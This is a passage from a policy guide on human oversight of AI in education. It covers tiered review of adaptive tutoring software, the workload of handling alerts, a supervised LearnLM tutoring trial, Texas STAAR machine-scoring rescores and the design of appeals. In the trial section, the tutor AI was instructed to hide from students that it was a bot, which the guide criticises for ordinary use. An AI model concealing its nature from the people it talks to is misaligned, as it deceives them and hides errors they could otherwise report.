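The provider can build these abilities into the software or tell the school what to arrange. Article 26, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the school to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The school must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and stop using the system if there is reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights.

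Judging by the Greek marking experiment, awareness of automation bias probably won't do much on its own. Teachers won't press the stop button if it leaves 28 children with nothing to do, so a "safe state" has to mean that the class can carry on with a worksheet or a fixed set of exercises and that nobody loses any work.

Data protection regulators have their own test, which decides whether a person was really involved in a decision. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2026), consulted on new guidance until 29 May. Under the draft, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer must:

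- look at the decision at a point where the review can affect it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic and limits
- take the relevant data into account

This applies to every decision about a person, and the review has to come before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The Dutch regulator's guidance of July 2025 adds that reviewers should weigh relevant factors that the algorithm never had, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The five sums Rosa did on paper are an example of such a factor.

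The ICO's draft also lists "personalised learning", alongside grades, as an area where a decision may have a significant effect, so it is less certain that three weeks on fractions fall below the UK's legal threshold. If they meet it, the UK safeguards for automated decisions apply, though a school that already offers a notice like Rosa's, a short check and a teacher to ask would have most of those safeguards in place.

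### Whether oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is the best-known criticism of such rules. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that people mostly can't do the overseeing the policies expect. The policies then make matters worse by letting an agency buy a faulty tool, assign an employee to oversee it and say that a human is in charge.

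An earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen suggests that the human can even add to the problem. People judged defendants awaiting trial, some of them using an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in some conditions the score widened the racial gap in their decisions.

A parent might complain that a tutoring program rejects decimals, and the school might reply, correctly, that teachers can always override it. Because they can, nobody would ask the provider to fix the marking.

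One reply is that oversight fails when organisations set it up badly, and that they could do better. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and fitting intentions. A teacher might lack self-control because she is exhausted in the last lesson of the day, or have the wrong intentions because her head teacher praises classes that finish the most modules. Gaube, Langer and colleagues similarly say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that oversight has to be deliberate, with named people who have training and a place in the organisation. Like Green, they also warn against giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

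In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues against human oversight. He says people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore the machine's advice when it would help most. He concludes that decision makers who know this about themselves should commit in advance to deferring to the AI. The algebra trial gives this some support, since the students whom teachers moved on did worse than their classmates. But deferring would have left Rosa on fractions, because the software relied on faulty data. A teacher could instead commit in advance to accepting the result of a short check, which would protect Rosa from both the software's mistakes and the teacher's.

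Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and put both to the public for approval. The replies don't really answer his point that the burden of proof is on whoever relies on the oversight. A school can start by estimating the workload, which takes a few minutes and rules out many plans.

### Seven hundred choices a lesson

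Suppose a class has 28 students and the software makes a choice for each of them every two minutes. In a 50-minute lesson, that is 700 choices. A teacher who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly two hours. Reviewing them all during the lesson would leave her about four seconds per choice and no time for anything else.

More time wouldn't solve the problem, because people are bad at watching a machine that is usually right. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, trace this to a 1983 paper on automation by Lisanne Bainbridge. They also cite an experiment in which people with a very reliable automated aid missed 55% of the events it failed to flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of every case the strongest and slowest form of control, and says it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. It recommends matching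 the form of oversight to what is at stake.

### Three tiers

For adaptive tutoring this leads to three tiers, which differ in when a person gets involved.

| Tier | Decisions | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, with a student challenge | Next exercise; hint | The software decides. The student can skip, ask for a check or call the teacher | There are hundreds a day, each lasts minutes, and the student is the first to notice a bad one |
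| Automatic, with an alert for exceptions | Pace; permission to move on | The software decides. The teacher hears about it when a problem persists | Errors add up over weeks, and some students won't complain |
| Human decision first | Report that feeds a grade; course placement | Nothing takes effect until a named person has decided | There are few of them, they last for months and they are hard to reverse |

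Alerts are decisions too, and they belong in the middle tier as long as they reach only the class teacher. An alert that goes to parents, next year's teacher or a student's file can affect the student for a long time, so somebody should confirm it before it is shared.

The human-first tier is manageable because it is small. Placing 28 students once a year, at ten minutes each, takes 4 hours and 40 minutes. Grading takes more work. In *I Built an AI Grading Tool* (Swanson, 2026), Steven Swanson, an American engineering teacher, describes how two days of field trips left him with about 450 ungraded assignments. The AI tool he built could send a student a grade and comment before he had seen them. He removed that feature in April 2026, after a student thanked him for an encouraging comment he had never read. The tool now drafts every grade, and he checks each one against the work before returning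 it. Even at one minute each, checking 450 assignments would take seven and a half hours. A school that wants teachers to properly review everything that counts towards a grade may therefore need to count fewer pieces of work.

Small decisions also have to be able to move up a tier, or nobody will ever look at their combined effect. A few fixed triggers are enough:

- After ten problems on a skill without mastery, the software offers the student a short check and alerts the teacher if she fails it.
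- When a student has been on one topic for a week longer than most of the class, the teacher decides what happens next.
- When a student is a whole unit behind and is likely to miss a later topic such as algebra, the head of department decides, and tells the family, as for a course placement.

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. The last trigger matters most because it turns a year of small choices into one decision that a person makes and a family can appeal.

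In this scheme the teacher sees only the exceptions, so by the ICO's standard, decisions about pace and permission to move on would still be solely automated. That is acceptable if their effects are small or, in the UK, if the school provides the safeguards. The school shouldn't tell families that a teacher reviews every decision.

### What 45 alerts achieve

How well the middle tier works depends on the alerts, and a worked example shows how much can go wrong. The rates below are assumptions, chosen to be fairly kind to the software:

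- 2% of the 700 choices are wrong, which makes 14 errors a lesson.
- Alerts catch 80% of the errors, or about 11.
- Alerts also go off for 5% of the 686 correct choices, or about 34.
- The teacher fixes 60% of the errors that she hears about.

The teacher gets about 45 alerts in the lesson, one every 66 seconds, and three in four are false. She fixes 6.7 of the 14 errors, just under half. This is still much better than checking at random, where reviewing 70 choices would take her 12 minutes and find one or two errors.

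The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Alerts in the lesson | Errors left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 7.3 |
| Alerts catch 95% of errors instead of 80% | 48 | 6.0 |
| False alarms on 2.5% of correct choices instead of 5% | 28 | 7.3 |
| The teacher fixes 90% of the errors she hears about | 45 | 3.9 |
| The software makes half as many errors | 40 | 3.6 |

Of the changes that reduce errors, better detection, which providers like to advertise, helps least. The alerts missed only 2.8 of the 7.3 errors left in the original example. The teacher was alerted to the other 4.5 but didn't fix them. Cutting false alarms does nothing by itself, but it is probably the most realistic way to get a teacher from fixing 60% of flagged errors to fixing 90%, since hardly anyone can deal with an alert every 66 seconds while teaching.

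Reducing the software's errors helps most, and it adds nothing to the teacher's work. If a provider changes its software to accept 0.5 for 1/2, that error disappears from every later lesson, whereas a teacher would have to watch for it every day.

The example also leaves out the errors a teacher will introduce by acting on some of the 34 false alarms. The tutors in the study by Chen and colleagues disagreed with about one in five of the AI's correct verdicts. At that rate she would overturn about seven correct choices while fixing 6.7 wrong ones, and the lesson would end with about as many errors as without her. That is a strong reason for an alert to lead to a short check before any override.

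Sending 45 checks a lesson isn't practical either, because at three to five questions each, they would take up between a fifth and a third of the class's exercises. Rosa's 25 fractions questions in a lesson all follow from one wrong estimate, so the software should judge that estimate once instead of alerting the teacher to single choices. If each student works on two topics in a lesson, there are 56 combinations of student and topic to judge. With the same error rates, the teacher gets three or four alerts, about one of them real, and has several minutes for each. The software can run the check before it alerts her.

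An alert is still useful when the student fails the check. The software was right that she can't add fractions, but she has been stuck for ten problems and needs someone to teach her. Alerts that reveal no error in the software are therefore often the best use of the teacher's time.

An alert about stuck students doesn't help those whom the software moved on too soon, because they don't look stuck yet. They need the same later check on skipped topics that follows a teacher's override.

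### Dashboards and live alerts

Software can show a teacher problems through a dashboard, which she has to open, or a live alert, which reaches her during the lesson. A dashboard doesn't interrupt her, but it only helps if she finds the time to check it and looks at the right students.

The most detailed evidence on how people review a dashboard comes from hiring. The ICO looked at employers who used automated scores to sort job applicants and who said that managers reviewed every applicant. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager who had been trained to review everyone studied the candidates marked green but only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

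A teacher with a class dashboard would probably do the reverse and go to the red students first, which is usually right. But students the software has moved on too soon will be green, and so will the strong student who has been doing needless practice for weeks. A dashboard for placements has the same weakness as the hiring one, since a teacher may look hard at the borderline students and accept the placement of everyone in the bottom group without much checking. Listing students alphabetically and hiding the colours until the teacher has made a first judgement would help and take little effort.

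In a 2018 classroom experiment on live alerts, Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven gave teachers smart glasses that showed symbols above pupils' heads, for instance when a pupil working with an equation tutor was stuck or misusing the hints. The 286 middle-school pupils learned more when their teacher had the full version than when the teacher had no glasses, or had glasses without the analysis of who needed help. The gap between weaker and stronger pupils also narrowed. The researchers had built the tool themselves and the study was short, so some of the effect may come from novelty. Teachers used the alerts to go and help pupils, and the experiment didn't measure whether they corrected the software.

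A live alert is worth the interruption when a child is stuck now and a teacher can help in the next few minutes. Slow problems, such as a pace that is a little too fast every day, can wait for a weekly look at the dashboard. That look should include some students without any alerts. A teacher who reviews three students a week in rotation, at five minutes each, gets through a class of 28 about four times in a school year.

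Alerts also need a rule for when nobody answers. If the teacher is ill and the substitute doesn't know the software, the student shouldn't stay stuck until the teacher returns. A sensible default is for the software to offer a different topic after two lessons without an answer and send the alert to a second named person.

### A tutor who approves every message

Chatbot tutors make the workload problem worse because there are more messages than exercises, and each message needs reading. One trial took the strictest approach and had a person approve every message. Google's LearnLM team and the British maths platform Eedi report it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). LearnLM is a version of Gemini that Google tuned for teaching.

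The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a pre-written hint and 74 to chat with a tutor whenever they got the first question of a short unit wrong. They also randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers. They had to approve, edit or replace each message LearnLM drafted, and keep revising it until they would be happy to send it as their own.

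Tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted unchanged, or 76.4% counting those where they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. Students tutored this way did at least as well as those with a human tutor.

| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
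| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most interesting because it shows how students did on a new topic without help. LearnLM led the human tutors there by 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 ahead. Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat hints on the first two outcomes. The same tutors worked in both kinds of chat, and several said they had learned new ways of asking questions from LearnLM's drafts, so the trial may understate the difference.

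The trial can't show whether the supervision mattered, because no students used LearnLM without it. The edits give some idea of what would have been different. About 44% of them changed the pace, typically to let a student who already had the answer move on instead of being asked why. One tutor described a child saying, "No, I've got it." Another 34% made a message clearer or more accurate, and 20% changed the tone.

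Students could have made many of those edits themselves with an "I can already do this" button and a short check. That option would give a school without a standby team of tutors much of the benefit.

The researchers found no harmful content and only five factual errors, which they give as 0.1% of all drafts. But 0.1% is a minimum, because after the trial the tutors reviewed only the 926 drafts they had changed, and the audit would have missed any wrong statement that a tutor had approved without noticing. The tutors changed a quarter of the messages, which suggests that they were reading them. Tutors will find it harder to keep reading as models improve and drafts need fewer changes.

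The trial didn't measure time properly, so the researchers ran a small simulation afterwards, with six tutors and six colleagues playing students. Supervised chats took longer than unaided ones (5.1 minutes against 3.9), but a tutor could handle 3.5 at once instead of 2.3. A supervising tutor could therefore complete about 41 chats an hour instead of 35, which cut the cost of a chat by 14%, from £1 to 86p. These figures are for tutors working at their limit, since each test ended when the tutor pressed a "HELP" button or fell silent for a minute.

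At that speed, the tutor has about 11 seconds per message in a typical eight-turn chat, including time to read what the student wrote. If all 28 students in a class chatted at once, the class would need eight tutors. Approving every message therefore suits a remote tutoring service or the first weeks of a pilot, but a classroom teacher couldn't do it while teaching.

The evidence on chatbots without a supervisor is mixed. Qadir and Mumtaz cite a study from the Wharton business school in which students who practised with a chatbot did better during practice, but then scored 17% worse on an exam without it than students who had never had one. A second version, instructed to give hints instead of answers, largely avoided that harm. So careful setup can replace some of the supervision. A trial that gave students the same chatbot with and without a person approving its messages would show how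 much.

LearnLM was also instructed not to let students know it was a bot. Students had agreed to a trial in which tutors might use AI, but they couldn't tell whether a particular chat involved it. Hiding this makes the comparison fairer, but it would be a bad rule for ordinary use. Swanson found that his students readily say the AI got something wrong and ask for full credit, but won't tell him to his face that he made a mistake. This is one teacher's impression, but if it holds elsewhere, telling students which decisions the AI made will bring more errors to light.

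### Who does what

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight means correcting single outputs, systemic oversight means looking at patterns over time and changing the system, and compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient while someone else monitors whether the AI is getting worse.

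A classroom teacher can do only the real-time part of oversight. She sees only her own students, so she can't tell when the program is rejecting decimal answers in every class, and she can't change the contract with the vendor. Schools that give her the whole job make her responsible for problems she can't detect or fix.

| | Before the software goes live | During the year | When something is wrong |
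|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher** | Practises the override, the check and the stop button on a test account | Answers alerts, looks at three students a week, decides grades | Runs a check, overrides if necessary, reports the fault |
| **School leader** | Sets the tiers and thresholds, names a second person for alerts, finds the time | Reviews unanswered alerts and repeated faults across classes | Suspends the feature, tells families and the provider |
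| **Provider** | Demonstrates each of the Article 14 abilities and explains what triggers an alert | Keeps the logs available and announces changes to the model or threshold | Fixes the fault and finds other students it affected |

Schools most often neglect the school leader's column, putting a name on the policy and nothing else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies a test from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who were writing about autonomous weapons. It must be possible to trace what a system does to a person who understood it and could influence it. A deputy head who has never opened the software and can't change its settings fails the test, however clear the policy is. In a small school, one person may be both teacher and leader, which is fine as long as that person has the administrator's login.

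The same book says that overriding the software shouldn't make an overseer do worse against a performance target. If a school ranks classes by minutes on the software or modules completed, a teacher who takes Rosa off the program to teach her for ten minutes lowers her own figures. The school leader should drop such rankings, or at least exclude the time when a teacher has taken a student off the software.

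A teacher can delegate some oversight tasks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) counts passing an intervention to somebody else as part of oversight. A teaching assistant, for example, can sit with a student who is doing three questions on paper. Only the decision about what to do with the result must stay with someone authorised to make it.

The legal minimum of six months for keeping logs is too short for schools. An answer logged in October will be gone by May, when the school is deciding next year's groups and a family may want to see why. Keeping the logs until the time limit for appeals has passed would avoid this, and deleting them then would ensure that the school doesn't hold children's data longer than it needs to.

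Teachers also have to stay good at the work they oversee. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI by practising the work, which the AI now does instead. It offers no data for this, and teachers still talk to students all day. But a new teacher who has never had to work out from a page of fractions what a child has misunderstood won't learn to do so from a dashboard. Setting and marking one piece of work per unit without the software would maintain this skill and give the teacher evidence that doesn't come from the learner model.

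The weekly review of three students takes nine hours over a 36-week year. With the placements, the total is nearly 14 hours per class, before any grading. A secondary teacher with five classes would need about 68 hours, or almost two hours a week. The "necessary support" in Article 26 has to include those hours. A school that can't provide them should use the software for less, for example only for practice and not for placing students.

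## Running an appeal against a decision that counts

Even when a named person decides every grade and placement, some decisions will be wrong, and families will want someone else to review them. A formal appeal suits decisions about grades, placement and progression to the next year or course.

Some families have a legal right to an explanation or a human review, but a school can offer appeals to everyone without working out which families have that right. Events in Texas show how much an appeal depends on details such as who can file, who pays and where the corrected result ends up.

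### Rescoring in Texas

Students in Texas public schools take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) from third grade on. They generally need to pass five end-of-course tests to earn a diploma, and a student who fails any STAAR test must get extra instruction, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

Since December 2023, an automated scoring engine has marked the written answers first. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that the engine is trained on answers people have already marked and has to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. At least a quarter of the answers then go to a person, whose score replaces the engine's. These include unusual answers and ones the engine scored with low confidence, which are often on the border between two scores.

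A district that doubts a score can ask for a person to mark the answer again. Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026) reports 2,758 requests on the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, about twice as many as the year before. Computers had given the original score in 58% of these cases, and people in the rest.

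A point or two can matter a lot to a student. In 2025, Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas had 59 tests rescored, and 22 scores went up, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Seven students went from failing English to passing. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team.

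### Why the figures don't give an error rate

About 21% of the 2026 rescoring requests led to a higher score. This isn't the engine's error rate on essays, because districts choose which tests to send and mostly choose ones they expect to go up. The share was nearer 30% in 2025, when districts sent a third as many. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that less than 0.5% of all open-ended reading answers changed. The state prefers this figure, but it is misleading too, because nobody had asked for a second look at most of the rest.

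Texas also doesn't let a score fall on review, so the figures leave out essays that the engine marked too generously. Even if the engine were unbiased, some scores would rise on review. Suppose two careful markers would disagree about 30 essays in every 100, and the second is as likely to go higher as lower. Rescoring would then raise 15 scores in every 100 only because markers vary. On 64,489 requests, that is about 9,700 raised scores, nearly three quarters of the actual number. The 30% is an assumption, but the example shows that many corrections could occur without anything being wrong with the engine.

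In July 2025, a Texas appeals court ruled against districts that had challenged the state's testing system. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether the scoring engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

The 58% also does not show that the engine does worse than people. Computers give the final score to roughly three quarters of written answers, so if anything they are underrepresented among the corrections. Per answer, human scores were raised about twice as often, but that comparison is unfair to the human scorers because the state sends them the borderline and unusual answers, where a second marker is most likely to disagree.

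In 2025, Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for re-marking, and 85% came back with higher scores. Nearly 40% of them gained at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Across Texas, scores rose on about seven in ten of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. Districts chose which tests to submit here too, but two competent markers shouldn't often differ by 4 points out of 10, so the Dallas result is hard to put down to ordinary variation. A cluster like this is a good reason to re-mark a sample of all third-grade essays, including those nobody has complained about.

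The state's own annual check helped twice as many students as the requests did, and nobody had to file anything. Menchaca's *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (2026) reports that about 27,200 students got extra credit in September 2026 after experts reviewed questions that students answer by typing a number, word or phrase. The scoring engine had marked none of these answers.

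### Telling the family

Families can't appeal against a decision they don't know about, and they won't know to mention the software unless someone tells them it played a part. The easiest notice to give is a line in the school's policy about its use of AI, but hardly anyone will read that, and it doesn't show whether AI was used in a decision about a particular child. Sending a notice with each decision takes more work, but there are few such decisions and the office can use a template.

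A bill in the Texas Legislature for the 2025–26 school year proposed that if a student failed a machine-marked test, a written request would be enough to have a person mark the answer again, free of charge. Parents would get a notice that included their right to a rescore.

The notice could go out after the decision or before it takes effect. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) takes ideas for appeals against algorithms from Australian administrative law, where best practice is to warn people of a likely adverse decision and let them respond. Warning students first adds a week, but it catches simple mistakes, such as a brother's answers recorded on a student's account, before anyone needs to appeal. Schools usually have that week for placements but may not for end-of-term grades, in which case they will have to send the notice with the result.

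The notice should include what the software suggested, what evidence it used, who made the decision, and how and by when to appeal. The school should also record which version of the software it was using. Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* describes a hypothetical tool that a university approves for drafting feedback, but which starts proposing grades after an update. If the school's template still reads "feedback only" after such a change, its notices will be unintentionally false.

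### Who can file, and who pays

In Texas, a parent who doubts a score has to persuade the school district to request a rescore. Only the district's testing staff can submit the request, and it needs a purchase order number, according to the Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events*. If the score doesn't rise, the district pays $50. If every unsuccessful request in 2026 led to a charge, districts owed about $2.5 million, or roughly $190 for each score that went up. The $2.5 million is much less than the extra $15 million to $20 million a year that the state says human marking of everything would cost.

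A fee discourages hopeless requests. Districts can afford to risk losing it, but most families at Thomas Jefferson couldn't. Its principal, Ben Jones, said parents there, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50 on a second opinion.

When the institution decides which cases to send, it also has its own interests. STAAR results feed into the A–F ratings of schools and districts. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises the Tribune's reporting, mentions a district that submitted students who were two points short of the next performance level. Another district, North East, took no part because it decided that requests wouldn't help its scores or ratings. That may have been a reasonable use of public money, but a student whose essay was badly marked and whose score fell in the middle of a performance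 level had no way to appeal without the district.

Texas has also begun to rescore some answers without a request. House Bill 8 requires the state to rescore the writing part of a reading test, at no cost to the district, if one more point would lift the student to the next performance level. The requirement takes effect in 2027–28, when a new test replaces STAAR, but the state began early, with the December 2025 tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*.

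| Who starts the review | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| The student or parent | They know the student's work and care most about the result | Many won't know how, or won't dare |
| The school or district | It can compare many results and spot a pattern | It may choose the cases that help its own ratings |
| Nobody; the rule triggers it | It reaches families who would never ask | It misses errors that are far from the boundary |

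A school can use all three. Appeals should be free, and the school should accept them by email, on a one-page form or in a conversation that a member of staff writes down. It should ask only which decision is in dispute and what seems wrong with it. A teacher should be able to file for a student, and an older student should be able to file without a parent. The school can also automatically review any placement that falls just below the cut-off. Free appeals may attract more weak cases, which a school with a few dozen appeals a year can handle but a state with 3.2 million test-takers might not.

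### Where the student goes in the meantime

An appeal about next year's group may still be undecided when lessons start. Until it is decided, the school can place the student in the lower group she was assigned or the higher one she is asking for.

Texas partly recognised the problem by treating high school scores from spring 2026 as preliminary until July, to give districts time to request rescores, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026). But in 2025 the rescored results arrived weeks after school ended, and in the meantime some Dallas students thought they had failed and might have to take a remedial class. Calling a score preliminary doesn't help a student much if people make plans based on it before the rescore arrives.

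England cancelled its 2020 A-level exams, which decide university places, because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, instead calculated grades with a formula that relied heavily on each school's past results. The formula lowered almost 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. Students got their results on 13 August. Four days later, after protests, Ofqual gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. By then, universities had filled places on popular courses, and some students who now had the grades they needed had to wait a year. Holding places for these students until their grades were corrected would have protected them.

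Keeping the student in the higher group also has a drawback. If only one appeal in five succeeds, as in Texas in 2026, four students in five will spend a few weeks in lessons that are too hard and then move down in front of their classmates. But those who win won't have missed weeks of teaching that they would have to catch up on while learning new topics. The stronger argument for the higher placement is that having to make room for the student gives the school a reason to decide quickly, whereas it loses nothing by being slow if she stays in the lower group. The higher placement is therefore the better default, provided that the appeal takes weeks and not a whole term.

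For a disputed grade, the equivalent is to mark it as provisional and not send it to anyone outside the institution. Safety is an exception. A nursing student who has failed a test on calculating drug doses can keep going to lectures during her appeal, but she shouldn't give patients drugs.

### Who reviews, and what they see

The teacher who made the decision is the quickest person to ask and knows the student best, and a five-minute conversation should settle many disputes. If the family still disagrees, someone who had no part in the decision should review it, because few people are good at finding their own mistakes. A colleague from the same department knows the curriculum but has to work with the teacher who made the decision. Someone from another school is more independent but takes longer to arrange. For most placements, a colleague who has never taught the student is enough, and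 two small schools could review each other's placements.

Lyons and colleagues ask whether an algorithmic review would simply produce the same decision. It normally will if the program and data are the same, so running the software again isn't a review.

The reviewer should write down their own view of the student's work before seeing the software's estimate or the first decision. Otherwise these may steer their judgement, as the AI's feedback did with markers in the Jisc pilot. It makes sense to show them the software's file afterwards, including the log, because without the log they can't discover that the program rejects decimals. Reviewing in two steps adds perhaps twenty minutes to each appeal.

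In the second part, the reviewer needs a record that a person can check. Teachers in Houston had no such record when their school district used a statistical score called EVAAS to judge them and, in some cases, to end their contracts. The company behind the score kept its method secret. In 2017 a federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores and let their due process claim go to trial. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify. Lyons and colleagues describe this as a successful due process argument in court, though the case ended in a settlement. A school can adopt the same rule for appeals. If the provider can't or won't show the answers and marks behind an estimate, the estimate doesn't count, and the reviewer decides on the student's work alone.

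The reviewer also needs the power to change the decision. Australian law distinguishes merits review, where the reviewer considers whether the decision was right and can replace it, from judicial review, where a court considers only whether the process was lawful and can send the decision back. If a school reviews only the process, it can find that its staff followed every step and still leave a student in the wrong group. If the reviewer is junior to the head of department who made the placement, a deputy head should agree in advance to carry out whatever the reviewer decides.

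### Academic judgement

It matters that the school's or university's own appeal looks at the merits, because outside bodies generally won't. In England and Wales, university students can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement. The courts take the same approach. In 2000 the Court of Appeal said that any judgment by the courts on such matters would be "jejune and inappropriate". A judge who hasn't studied the subject can't reliably say whether an essay deserves 58 or 62, and courts that tried would face a great many such cases.

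American courts also generally defer to schools on grades, unless the school considered nonacademic factors, as Walsh (2026) reports in *What Happens When Parents Take Schools to Court Over Their Kids' Grades*.

The protection for academic judgement has limits. The OIA defines academic judgement as a matter on which an academic expert's opinion is essential, and a decision doesn't qualify just because an academic made it. The OIA can still examine the facts and whether the procedure was fair. Whether 0.5 equals 1/2 is a matter of fact, so a university that marked 0.5 wrong because the expected answer was 1/2 couldn't defend the mark as academic judgement.

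Jim Dickinson argued on Wonkhe in October 2026 that universities may lose this protection if they let machines mark. The protection assumes that an expert judged the work, so a student can't dispute the judgement but can dispute whether anyone made one. That is a question of fact, which the OIA can investigate. In a case it published in July 2025, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied this, and the OIA found it reasonable to give the marker's account more weight than an AI-detection result. Once AI is an official part of marking, the marker can no longer simply deny that AI was involved.

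The argument is convincing within its limits, but nobody seems to have tested it in a case about machine marking. A lecturer who reads an essay, sees the AI's mark of 62 and agrees with it has arguably formed a view. It would be hard to prove otherwise, unless he was logged approving thirty essays in ten minutes. If a student did win on this point, the likely remedy would be a proper re-mark by a person, not a higher mark from the ombudsman.

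The university can offer a re-mark at the internal appeal, before anyone complains to the ombudsman. If the academic who re-marks the work hasn't seen the AI's mark, the final mark is plainly an expert's judgement, which is good for the university as well as the student.

Two Australian universities have different rules on AI in marking, according to Internet Policy Review. The University of Melbourne lets staff use AI to help evaluate students' work, as long as they review its output and remain responsible for the academic judgement. The University of Sydney doesn't allow AI-driven marks or grades in summative assessment, but it permits approved AI tools for formative assessment and feedback.

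Sydney's rule makes appeals simpler. If an AI mark was used in a final grade, someone broke the rule, and a reviewer can establish that without re-reading the essay. Under Melbourne's rule, the reviewer must find out whether the staff member genuinely reviewed the work, which requires evidence such as notes made before the AI's output appeared. But Melbourne's staff can use AI where it might save time or catch an inconsistent mark. If an update makes a feedback tool start proposing grades, a Sydney lecturer who accepts one is breaking the rule, while a Melbourne lecturer can click "confirm" and may still believe that nothing has changed.

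A school whose teachers are short of time would do better to use Sydney's rule for grades. It can't use that rule for placements if it bought the software to recommend them, so for those decisions it needs Melbourne's rule and a blind reviewer.

### Deadlines and reasons

An appeal has two deadlines, one for the family and one for the school. Texas gave districts two weeks, from 15 to 29 January 2026, to request rescores of the December 2025 tests (Texas Education Agency, 2026). That may be enough for a testing office that does this every year. A family needs longer to find the notice, ask a teacher what it means and perhaps get it translated, and four weeks seems fair. A family that later discovers the data were wrong should still be able to have the record corrected, even if it is too late to change the student's group.

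Fifteen school days is a realistic deadline for the school, and a later example shows how it can fit everything in. If the school misses the deadline, it is better for the higher placement to become final, unless the family caused the delay. A disorganised school will then put some students in the wrong group, but a teacher can still move them later in the ordinary way. If the school could just apologise and carry on, the deadline would mean little.

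The family should get reasons whether it wins or loses. In the Australian model that Lyons and colleagues describe, a statement of reasons sets out the important facts, the evidence for them and why they led to the decision. This is more useful than a single sentence such as "the panel upheld the decision", which gives nobody anything to disagree with.

*Harmonizing Human and Algorithmic Assessment* (2025) asks whether the duty to give reasons for a grade already covers machine marking or whether machine marking needs its own rules. If human and machine marking are equivalent, the existing duties apply, but if they aren't, legislators may have to write new duties and shift some responsibility from teachers to developers. Either way, a school can already require the same reasons for every decision, whether a person or a system suggested it, and refuse to accept "the system recommended it"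 as a reason.

### The remedy, and every record the error reached

The reviewer can make a new decision or send the case back to the teacher who made the first one. Sending it back respects the teacher's role but takes longer and risks getting the same decision, so it makes sense only when the reviewer lacks information that the teacher could get.

Schools also have to decide whether an appeal can leave a student worse off. In Texas it can't, but in England a review of a GCSE or A-level mark can lower it. If marks can fall, only students who believe they have a case will appeal, and errors get corrected in both directions, but cautious students with a good case will stay silent. If marks can only rise, students who appeal benefit from ordinary variation between markers. That advantage hardly matters when a maths group has room for one more, but it matters a lot when students compete for thirty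 places, since every raised mark may push someone else out. For most school decisions, appeals should only be able to raise marks, but competitive decisions need a rule that lets marks move in both directions.

A student who wins her appeal late will also have missed some teaching. If she joins the higher group three weeks into term, the remedy should include teaching her what the group has already covered.

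The last step, getting a corrected score into the records that use it, is the easiest to forget. In Texas, corrections reach the final reports that the state uses for accountability only if districts submit them within a set window. Later corrections only go into routine updates. The Star-Telegram reports that Arlington met the window, sending tests for rescoring in June. In late July, though, the state told the district that a problem on the state's side would keep the new results out of the school ratings. The district had to plan a second appeal, against the ratings, to get the new results counted.

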